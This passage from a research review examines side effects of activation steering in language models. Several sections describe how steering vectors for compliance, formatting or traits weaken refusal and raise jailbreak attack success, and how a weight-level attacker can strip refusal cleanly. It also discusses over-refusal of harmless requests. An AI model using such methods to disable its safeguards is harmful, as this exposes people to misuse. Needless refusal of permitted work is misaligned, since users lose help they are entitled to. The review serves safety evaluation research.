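A positive number means that steering *i* should strengthen *j*. Swapping *i* and *j* gives (Wvⱼ) · rᵢ, which can have the opposite sign. The method also covers behaviours that no vector can steer, because it needs only a probe for them.

For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it predicted the correct sign 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been correct 50% to 58% of the time.

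Raw cosine, however, was right about 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from zero. The forecast had a clearer advantage in ranking. For vectors it had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine. Noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect forecast to a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91.

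These correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours whose probes worked well enough. Across all 67 behaviours, they fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. Tuning the map also required measured side effects for other behaviours, which a developer starting without any measurements would not have. With a fixed setting instead of a tuned one, the correlations on the two Gemma models fell from 0.35 and 0.39 to 0.27 and 0.33.

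The forecasting method is poor at finding the largest side effects. The 10% of side effects it ranked highest included only about a fifth of them, although it predicted the right sign for at least 90% of those it found. A much simpler rule, which ranks behaviours by how much they usually change whatever the developer steers, does better. Of the five behaviours this rule flagged for each vector, 42% to 54% had one of the largest side effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecasting method. The rule needs an existing table of measurements, but its results suggest that every test should include a few sensitive behaviours.

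Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. Ong and colleagues replaced the propagation map's output with the real change in activations after steering, and the forecasts improved little on one model and not at all on another. When they refitted the probes on steered activations, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A probe that detects a behaviour in ordinary text may therefore measure it incorrectly in steered text.

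### From a sweep to suppression

These results cover a sweep from negative to positive coefficients, but a developer suppressing a behaviour uses only the negative half. If the relationship is linear, suppression produces half the published change with the opposite sign, and its median side effect would be between 0.10 and 0.13 points.

A straight-line fit can also hide a difference between the effects of negative and positive coefficients. Suppose a neighbouring behaviour scores 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 at coefficients of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The fitted slope is 0.5, which implies that full suppression lowers the score by a point, but suppression changes nothing because ordinary replies already have the lowest possible score. The reverse can also happen when ordinary replies score near the top of the scale and have little room to rise.

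Ong and colleagues tested how well the lines fit and found significant curvature in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Allowing for a curve usually improved the fit only slightly. The line is therefore a reasonable first guess for suppression, but any particular side effect needs its own test at negative coefficients. Fitting a separate line to the zero and negative coefficients would estimate the side effects of suppression more directly, but the published table combines all five coefficients.

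### Steering against hallucination and bias

Another benchmark is closer to the situation of a developer who wants to reduce a behaviour. In *SteeringControl*, later renamed *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered models to hallucinate less and show less social bias. They also steered them to comply with harmful requests, which suppresses refusal, a behaviour that developers usually want to keep.

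The study compared five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. DIM and ACE remove a direction from the activations, and ACE then restores an average value in its place. CAA, PCA and LAT add a vector and differ mainly in how they find it. The 17 test datasets also cover behaviours that were not being steered, such as sycophancy, brand bias, reasoning, moral judgement and political views.

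Siu and colleagues measure success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. Their entanglement score measures how far performance shifts on the behaviours outside the target. Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives the benefit per unit of side effect. These are the ratios for Qwen-2.5-7B:

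| Method | Complying with harmful requests | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 9.40 | 1.16 | 2.09 |
| DIM | 4.48 | 0.49 | 6.76 |
| CAA | 0.16 | 0.23 | −0.05 |
| LAT | 0.30 | 0.89 | 8.70 |
| PCA | 0.19 | 0.57 | 5.18 |

No method is best for all three targets. Refusal was the easiest behaviour to remove with few side effects. This is a safety concern because an attacker with access to the weights can make a model comply while leaving much of its other behaviour intact. Reducing hallucination caused far more side effects per unit of success. The high ratios of effectiveness to side effects for bias are weak evidence that a method works well, because a method that does very little also has few side effects. LAT, for example, had one of the best ratios for bias but did little to reduce it.

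Social behaviours such as sycophancy and the tendency to prolong conversations changed most, along with moral and political judgements, while reasoning was robust. Some of the changes were hard to anticipate:

- Steering against hallucination moved political answers in opposite directions in different models.
- Steering against bias changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen.
- Two methods for reducing invented facts in Llama had opposite effects on a related fault, contradicting the text in the prompt: PCA reduced it and CAA made it worse.
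- Removing refusal with DIM made Llama and Qwen less likely to shift the meaning of an opinion while rewording it.

Models steered against bias also sometimes stopped giving valid answers to questions about political opinions. This happened often enough that the researchers scored these questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options, whether or not it wrote either of them. This metric isolates changes in political leaning, but it hides the invalid answers, which a user would notice first.

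Reasoning was robust partly because the researchers, by default, rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they were targeting. This removed refusal as effectively as unfiltered steering, with fewer side effects, but it worked badly for bias, probably because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions.

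This benchmark could hardly have detected the pattern of elaborate versus terse replies that Ong and colleagues found, because it limits replies to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, and multiple-choice answers to one token. The tests of social behaviour are also small, with about 110 prompts each, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

### Steering two traits at once

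A developer may want to change several behaviours at once. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, made vectors for 19 general traits, including sarcasm, optimism and sycophancy, and added them to Qwen3-8B in all 171 possible pairs. They compared each trait's score out of 100 in a pair with its score when steered alone.

In 64 pairs both traits remained strong, and in 67 one remained strong while the other fell by more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, both fell by more than 20 points, and all 40 combined two traits that the unsteered model showed only weakly. Zeng and colleagues conclude that traits the model shows by default act as anchors. However, only three of the 19 traits were defaults, so every pair that supports this conclusion includes at least one of those three.

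Some pairs may also have failed simply because the total push was too strong for the model. The researchers applied both vectors at full strength, and two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector 41% longer than either. They did not test a trait vector together with a random one, so they cannot rule out this explanation.

These experiments measure how two intended changes interfere, not whether steering one trait changes others. They also use only positive coefficients, which matters most for traits the models show by default. The team chose nine such traits to describe a competent agent, including resourcefulness and ethical behaviour. The unsteered models already scored at least 70 on all nine, and steering raised the scores by less than four points on average. Because these traits had little room to rise but could still fall a long way, their stability under positive steering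 does not show how they would respond to suppression.

### How far to trust the judges

The broadest results all depend on language models as judges, and the check against human ratings is limited. One member of Ong and colleagues' team rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours, without seeing the judge's scores but starting from ratings that a language model had drafted. The rank correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and passed the team's standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and the use of analogies. Initiative and giving examples, which are central to the main pattern, did not meet the standard.

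A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93). The scores are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one model, but both models could misjudge initiative or expertise in the same way. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b both as the judge and as one of the tested models, so it scored some of its own replies.

Tests with an answer key avoid this problem, and some of them also show side effects. Siu and colleagues scored moral judgement against correct answers and found that steering sometimes made it worse, although scores on the reasoning tests stayed about the same. However, tests with an answer key don't measure most of what a judge scores, such as empathy or initiative.

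The evidence on model size is mixed. Ong and colleagues found more side effects in their 12-billion-weight model than in their 4-billion-weight one, but they also steered the larger model more strongly. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns in Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Cho and colleagues found only weak side effects in GPT-5-mini when it was helping with tasks, but they steered it with instructions rather than vectors. The largest model that any of these researchers steered through its activations has about 20 billion weights, so the rates of side effects may not hold for the much larger systems that companies deploy.

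All four studies also score single replies. In a long conversation or a multi-step task, a model works from its own earlier output, so a slight loss of initiative in each reply could add up to a large change in what it gets done.

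## Reducing over-refusal and its effect on refusal of harmful requests

A steered model's average scores on ordinary prompts are a poor guide to how it responds to people trying to misuse it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A developer who suppresses over-refusal still wants the model to refuse requests that really are harmful.

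### Why the two kinds of refusal are hard to separate

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) note that models refuse harmless and harmful requests through partly shared representations. Researchers usually find a model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Harmful requests tend to have both harmful aims and alarming words, so the direction probably represents some of each, even though a request like the prop-knife question can contain alarming words without a harmful aim.

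Suppose a model refuses any request that reads above 4 along this direction. The prop-knife question reads 5, and a plain request for help with a weapon reads 8. Lowering every reading by 2 brings them to 3 and 6, so the model answers the prop-knife question and still refuses the weapon request. But some people disguise harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. If a jailbreak lowers the weapon request's reading from 8 to 5, the original model still refuses it. Steering lowers the reading further, to 3, and the model answers.

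Real refusal is more complicated than one threshold, but measured activations resemble this example. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, recorded activations at the last token of each request and reduced them to two dimensions. Adding a jailbreak to a harmful request moved its activation markedly closer to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer requests with activations in that region will also affect jailbroken harmful requests.

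### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé III divide specificity into three kinds, each with its own tests:

- General specificity means that steering preserves unrelated abilities. They tested fluency, general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).
- Control specificity means that steering preserves a closely related behaviour, in this case the refusal of plainly worded harmful requests.
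- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, in this case when a jailbreak precedes the harmful request.

They compared five ways of finding a steering direction in four open models with between 2 and 8 billion weights.

| Method | How it finds the direction |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | Subtracts one set's average activation from another's |
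| Linear probe | Trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and uses its weights |
| Supervised steering vector | Adjusts a vector until the desired replies become more probable |
| ReFT-r1 | Combines the aims of the probe and the supervised vector |
| Partial orthogonalisation | Takes an over-refusal direction and removes some of its overlap with true refusal |

Partial orthogonalisation has protection for the neighbouring behaviour built in. It starts with two directions:

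f = average(alarming but harmless requests) − average(ordinary requests)

t = average(harmful requests) − average(ordinary requests)

With *t* scaled to length 1, the steering direction is

v = f − λ(f·t)t

where λ sets how much of the overlap to remove. The developer then ablates *v* from the model's activations. At λ = 1, *v* is perpendicular to *t*, so ablating it leaves the reading along *t* exactly as it was at that layer.

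The researchers gave the other four methods similar protection by including harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples of desired behaviour. They also used validation data to choose the strength and position for each vector that gave the largest gap between compliance with over-refused requests and compliance with harmful ones.

The table shows results for partial orthogonalisation, before and after steering. The safety score is one minus the harmfulness that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, assigns to the replies. The last column covers 100 harmful requests combined with 25 jailbreaks.

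| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

Over-refusal fell and the models still refused plain harmful requests, but they became less resistant to jailbreaks. The other methods had broadly the same effects. Safety with jailbreaks fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. On plain harmful requests, safety clearly fell only for the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.10, and for three methods on Llama-3.2-3B, by 0.07 to 0.08. General abilities declined significantly in only one case, when the supervised vector cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 0.62 to 0.33.

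Including harmful requests in the training examples made little difference. Without them, the four methods that had needed them reduced over-refusal about as well, and safety with jailbreaks fell by 0.09 to 0.32. The harmful examples were all plainly worded, so they gave the vectors no information about disguised requests. Even partial orthogonalisation, whose protection is exact, protects only the direction that separates plain harmful requests from ordinary ones. A model may use other cues to recognise a disguised request, and steering can still remove those.

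Goyal and Daumé III observe that the vectors that reduce over-refusal most also tend to weaken jailbreak resistance most. With harmful examples included, however, the supervised vector reduced the share of harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered in a second, harder test set by 21 percentage points, and safety with jailbreaks still fell by 0.19. A single threshold can't explain why the model became both more cautious about some harmless requests and easier to misuse.

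### Answers that ignore the supplied context

The same pattern appeared in a task unrelated to refusal. Models sometimes ignore a document in the prompt and answer from what they learned in training. Goyal and Daumé III steered against this using questions paired with altered passages, where the model was supposed to give the answer in the passage. One passage named Duke instead of Arkansas as the 1994 college basketball champion.

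The control test removed the passage and checked whether the model could still answer from memory. The robustness test supplied a related passage that did not answer the question, such as one about the 1996 championship. The correct behaviour was to ignore this passage.

Steering made Qwen2.5-7B follow the altered passages more often, raising its accuracy from 55% to between 76% and 82%. Its accuracy without a passage stayed within five points of the original 42%. With an irrelevant passage, however, accuracy fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%. The vectors apparently made the model rely on any text in its prompt. All the methods lowered accuracy with irrelevant passages in all four models, even though most had passed the control test.

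### Harm from vectors with other purposes

Steering does not always preserve refusal of plain harmful requests as well as it did in these experiments. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that steers its own model to make it more useful. Attackers can send prompts but cannot see or change the steering.

The team built one vector for compliance from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the openings of a refusal and a helpful reply. A second vector made models write in JSON, a structured data format. The team set each activation's projection onto this vector to the average for prompts that asked for JSON, which is gentler than shifting every activation by the same amount.

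Both vectors did their jobs. The compliance vector cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised its share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. But both also raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. These are the rates on 400 plainly worded harmful requests:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered towards JSON | Steered towards compliance |
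|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 11.5% | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 20% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites its request based on the model's replies succeeded 71% to 77% of the time on the unsteered models. Compliance steering raised this to between 81% and 94%, and JSON steering to between 80% and 90%. Two other automated attacks also became more effective on Llama-2-7B, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, was two extra successes. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports similar damage from steering vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

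Goyal and Daumé III may have seen so little damage on plain requests because they tuned the steering to avoid it. Another possible reason is that they changed only one token position at one layer, whereas Xiong and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote. Training on harmful examples is a less likely explanation, since Goyal and Daumé III found much the same result without them.

Xiong and colleagues trace the harm to the opening words of a reply. They compared the next-token predictions of the steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. A model usually continues as it began, whether it opened with an apology that leads to a refusal or started to help. This may be why a formatting vector can affect safety, since a JSON reply has to open with a bracket. The researchers also used t-SNE to map activations in two dimensions, and about 60% of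 harmful requests crossed to the harmless side after steering. This is weaker evidence because t-SNE distorts distances.

### When a vector points away from refusal

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors for traits other than refusal harm safety because they overlap with the refusal direction. They used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The traits included sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights.

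Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models easier to misuse, but a vector for cooperating with other AI systems made them harder to misuse.

The cosine between a vector and the refusal direction predicted these effects well. Under one type of jailbreak, its correlation with the change in attack success rate was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks more successful. There was no clear relationship in Qwen2.5-3B. The published p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from only about nine vectors.

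The same overlap affects harmless requests. Qwen models refused fewer of them when steered towards self-awareness, whose vector points away from refusal, and many more when steered towards opposition to LGBTQ rights. A developer would normally want to subtract the second vector. If its effect is linear, subtracting it would reduce over-refusal but also make the model easier to misuse.

These correlations seem to contradict Ong and colleagues, who found almost no relationship between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. However, their prompts were mostly harmless, so there was little refusal for steering to remove. Li and colleagues used harmful requests with jailbreaks, many of which were presumably close to the point where the model switches between refusing and complying. A small shift along the refusal direction would then change many replies. The cosine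 may therefore help predict attack success but be a poor predictor of refusal in everyday use.

A steering vector's refusal component may predict the change in attack success rate well without being its main cause. When Li and colleagues removed this component from each vector before steering, the average change shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

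Li and Kasneci support the first explanation in a follow-up study. They searched for the part of each steering vector that made attacks more successful, rather than assuming it lay along the known refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the known refusal direction from the vectors lowered the rate only to 33.6%, while removing the direction they had found lowered it to 15.7%, mostly without weakening the intended effect of steering.

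### Do random directions weaken refusal?

The choice of direction may matter less than these studies imply if any sufficiently strong disturbance weakens refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the activations of several open models and reported that compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors and 100 harmful requests, the compliance rate was 17% for Llama-3-8B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B. But Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed their judge's scores by only about 0.007 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

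The two teams steered at very different strengths. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors 0.75 to 2 times as long as the average activation, and the figure for Qwen2.5-7B comes from a strength of 1.5. Ong and colleagues kept the steering weak enough to leave the text intact, using strengths of at most 0.8 in the same model and 0.06 in their smallest one.

A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so a push of *c* times its length multiplies the total length by √(1 + c²). These models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. The original content therefore shrinks to 1/√(1 + c²) of its usual strength:

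| Push, relative to the activation's length | Original content that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 78% |
| 1.5 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |

At the steering strengths Korznikov and colleagues used for their main results, about half of the original signal disappears, including whatever the model uses to recognise a harmful request. They found that compliance eventually fell as steering strength increased, because the replies became incoherent. Their judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so these did not inflate the results.

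The measures also differ. Korznikov and colleagues counted individual harmful replies, while Ong and colleagues averaged refusal scores over all their prompts, only a sixth of which were borderline harmful. If steering moved a tenth of those borderline prompts from the highest refusal score to the lowest, the average would change by just 0.05 points.

Their straight-line fit could also miss a large effect, because the slope is zero if steering either way along a random direction weakens refusal equally. Li and Kasneci similarly found that both adding and subtracting ordinary steering vectors in Llama-3.1-8B often made attacks more successful. Under one type of jailbreak, the attack success rate rose by 37 points at a coefficient of 1.5 and by 13 points at −1.5.

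Both findings can therefore be correct. Weak random pushes have little effect on average behaviour, and very strong ones sometimes break refusal. The size of this second effect is less certain, since the conference version of *The Rogue Scalpel* gives a lower range of 1% to 13%. It also describes the harm from sparse autoencoder features as comparable to that from random vectors, whereas the 2025 version put it 2 to 4 percentage points higher. The similar harm suggests that, at such strengths, the concept a feature represents has little to do with the damage.

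Disturbance alone can't explain Li and colleagues' results, because some of their vectors made models much harder to misuse. It could explain part of the damage in Goyal and Daumé III's experiments, which had no random-vector control.

### Which tests would have missed the damage

Most published evaluations of steering do not check whether closely related behaviours survive hostile prompts, the test that exposed these problems. Goyal and Daumé III reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight covered fluency or general performance, only two covered a closely related behaviour (one of them partially), and none covered that behaviour under hostile prompts.

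Nearly all of Goyal and Daumé III's vectors left fluency, general knowledge and mathematics intact, so a developer who tested only these would have approved models with much weaker defences. Adding plain harmful requests to the tests would have revealed the damage that Xiong and colleagues found, but most of Goyal and Daumé III's steered models would still have passed. In the context experiments, a test without any passage would have missed the models' new tendency to rely on irrelevant passages.

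Testing against a single type of jailbreak can also give a misleading result. When Li and Kasneci steered Qwen2.5-14B with vectors for three traits at a coefficient of 1.5, the attack success rate rose by an average of 5 points for plain harmful requests, 14 points for one simple jailbreak and 48 points for one automated attack. Developers could tune their vectors against known jailbreaks, but Goyal and Daumé III warn that the protection may not extend to new ones.

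## Turning down social bias and single features

Steering against over-refusal can weaken one clearly related behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. Social bias has no single related behaviour to check, because stereotypes can affect anything a model writes about people. Side effects of steering against bias are therefore easier to miss, especially when a study reports only one bias score.

### Fewer stereotypes or fewer unrelated answers

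In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered pretrained and fine-tuned language models away from stereotypes. A pretrained model has only learned to predict text, while a fine-tuned one has had further training, for example to follow instructions. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed answers unrelated to the stereotype. The worse result is more relevant in practice because developers mostly deploy fine-tuned models.

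A single score can hide this difference. Suppose two models each give 100 answers, and a test measures bias as the share of stereotyped answers among those that either follow or contradict a stereotype. These figures are invented:

| | Stereotyped | Contrary to the stereotype | Unrelated | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models before steering | 50 | 30 | 20 | 62.5% |
| Model A after steering | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
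| Model B after steering | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

Both models now score 50%, which appears unbiased. Model A gives ten fewer stereotyped answers than before, but model B gives just as many. Model B's score improved only because answers contrary to the stereotype replaced all its unrelated answers. Publishing separate counts for the three kinds of answer would reveal this difference.

Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning that they bunch together around a few directions. Directions for unrelated behaviours would then overlap more, making steering less precise. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning has already removed many of a model's stereotyped answers. That would leave steering fewer to suppress, so a larger share of its effect would fall on something else.

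Other results for bias look better. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built eight steering vectors, each for one kind of bias, such as age, gender or race, from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Many of the questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so a model that picks the stereotyped person shows bias. Steering improved scores by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second bias test and 1% on a third. It beat fine-tuning in 12 of 17 comparisons and affected scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, less than the three other methods the team tried.

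The gains were smaller on the two tests the team had not used to tune the vectors, so part of the improvement may be specific to BBQ. MMLU is also the wrong test for the problem Raedler and colleagues found, because it measures what a model knows rather than how it answers questions about people.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features. Researchers hoped these features would be narrower than ordinary steering vectors, so that turning one down would disturb less of the model's other behaviour.

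The autoencoder has two parts. For an activation *h*, the encoder computes a strength *z* for every feature, and the decoder uses these strengths to build a copy of the activation, ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active at some positive strength. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. The copy is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

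loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Some autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

Goodfire trained an autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B with about 65,000 features, roughly 16 for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation.

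The loss has no term for what the model writes. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so its label describes what activates it. Changing the feature may have quite different effects from those the label suggests.

There are three common ways to turn a feature down. If the feature has direction *w*, of length 1, and strength *z*, they are:

- Subtraction: h′ = h − cw
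- Ablation: h′ = h − zw
- Scaling: h′ = h − (1 − α)zw, where α is the fraction of the feature to keep

Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 on one word and 0 on the next. Ablation subtracts 3 from the first activation along *w* and leaves the second unchanged. Subtraction with c = 10 subtracts 10 from both, so it can disturb text where the feature is inactive.

### Anthropic's case study

In 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed that amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. *Evaluating feature steering*, which Anthropic published that October, more systematically tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers added a multiple of each feature's direction to the model's activations, with a "steering factor" between −20 and 20. Negative factors correspond to the subtraction above. They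 then measured bias with BBQ, political opinions with questions about abortion and immigration, and general ability with MMLU and a set of medical research questions.

Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on ability, and this range was the same for all 29 features. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond it. Yet several features changed biases and opinions they were not supposed to affect even within the safe range:

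- As the factor for "gender bias awareness" rose from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.
- A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%.
- The feature for immigration itself changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

Read in reverse, the first result means turning down the gender feature lowered both kinds of bias. A developer might welcome this side effect, but couldn't have predicted it from the label, because the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. The immigration results are more worrying because someone choosing features by their labels would have picked one with almost no effect on immigration answers and overlooked one with a large effect.

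The most encouraging results came from turning features up. At a factor of 5, a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. A feature for neutrality also lowered bias in all nine BBQ categories, but may have slightly reduced accuracy. A third feature, for political neutrality, raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic treats 50% as neutral, but a model choosing at random between two options would also score 50%.

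These measurements were noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from just 10 sampled answers. They also steered the model while it read the question, so some effects may come from the model understanding the question differently. In preliminary experiments, ordinary instructions had side effects on political answers comparable to those of feature steering.

### Evidence since 2024

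Claude 3 Sonnet is now several generations old, but later work on other models has mostly supported Anthropic's caution. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying refusal features in the small model Phi-3 Mini increased over-refusal and lowered its scores on tests of facts and reasoning. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues compared several ways of intervening on interpretable units and found that they often made text less coherent and worked less well than prompting. *Mind the coherence gap* describes similar problems with a Goodfire tool that chooses and steers features automatically.

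Later research helps explain why labels are such poor guides. A 2025 study by Arad and colleagues, cited in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), scored features on how well they detect a concept in the input and how strongly they affect the output. Few features scored highly on both. Developers therefore need to choose features by testing their effect on the output, and Arad and colleagues argue that features chosen this way are good for steering.

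SHIFT, a technique Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, seemed to remove bias cleanly. They ablated the features related to gender in a classifier trained on biased data, which made it less biased. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the test, which uses short biographies, was too easy. Gender in a biography often shows in single words such as "she" or "his", so ablating features that only detect those words may be enough to reduce the bias. Stereotypes in open-ended writing seldom depend on a few words, so they are probably harder to remove.

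### When other features fill the gap

Suppressing one feature can also fail to stop a behaviour because other features produce it too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied this in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that tends to answer open questions about itself with philosophy. They found three features connected with this tendency, which they labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers ("I don't have personal thoughts") and wonder at the cosmos. The cosines between the features' directions range from −0.02 to 0.24, so the directions overlap little.

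They gave the model three questions about its interests and three unrelated tasks: a recipe for tomato soup, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. Subtracting any one feature at a moderate coefficient left the replies to the unrelated tasks intact. When they subtracted all three at the same coefficient, some replies kept their grammar and layout but lost their content. One recipe listed its difficulty as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)" and its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

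Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can substitute for one another. When one is suppressed, the model draws its content from the other two, and when all three are suppressed, it has nothing to draw on. They infer this from the model's replies. A more direct test would check whether the remaining features become more active when one is suppressed.

Subtracting three features also pushes the activations further than subtracting one, so the team ran several controls with pushes of about the same total size. They counted the replies that contained placeholder codes like those in the recipe:

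| Intervention | Replies with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| All three related features | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone, at double the coefficient | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The random directions show that the size of the push can't explain the placeholders. The comparison with a single feature is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 overlap slightly. The five other sets produced no placeholders, but between 8% and 54% of their replies broke down in other ways, such as repeating words, compared with 4% for the related features. Removing three features at this strength often damages a model's writing, and the kind of damage seems to depend on which features are removed.

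Results in two other models also support a narrower claim than the one about substitution. In Gemma-2-2B, subtracting three related features ruined 44% of replies to the unrelated tasks, while subtracting one of them at the same coefficient ruined none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 21% and 0%. But subtracting the single Llama feature harder, to match the total push of all three, ruined 12.5% of replies and made the vocabulary just as repetitive. Random pushes of about the same size ruined none. In Llama, then, pushing along directions the model uses does more damage than pushing along random ones, but most of the extra damage from suppressing three features may come from pushing harder. Goodfire's Llama autoencoder is also the only one of the three trained on the finished chat model, and fine-tuning can change a model's features.

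All these pushes were strong. In Qwen, the combined push was about 60% as long as the average activation in the prompt and slightly longer than the average activation in the replies. But a developer would often need pushes this strong. Subtracting the philosophy feature at double the moderate coefficient reduced the share of self-reflective replies containing the philosophical vocabulary from 93% to 9%. At that strength, subtracting any one of the three features also broke the explanation of a car engine.

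### What appears in place of the suppressed behaviour

Even when subtracting a single feature works as intended, the model writes something else in place of the suppressed behaviour. After the strong subtraction, Qwen replaced its philosophical questions with management talk about balancing automation and "strategic patience". The effect was clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a feature they had labelled as disclaimers about being an AI. The share of replies with such a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, but the model also began referring to itself as "we", as in "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". It did this in 6% of replies before steering and in all 36 replies afterwards.

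The Gemma replies were otherwise fluent and used as varied a vocabulary as ordinary ones, so a test of text quality would not have detected the side effect. The side effect was more consistent than the intended effect, but this finding rests on only three prompts, and the researchers didn't find an equally clear example among the 50 Qwen features they screened. They attribute this partly to the Qwen model's text becoming repetitive at the strengths needed to change its style. They don't estimate how common such switches are.

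### Why ablating one feature can look harmless

*Many Are My Names*, published in August 2026, suggests that ablation often understates what a feature does. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant character, the characters it plays and the characters in stories it writes. In a preliminary check, they ablated single features they knew were connected with particular behaviours, and the behaviours rarely changed.

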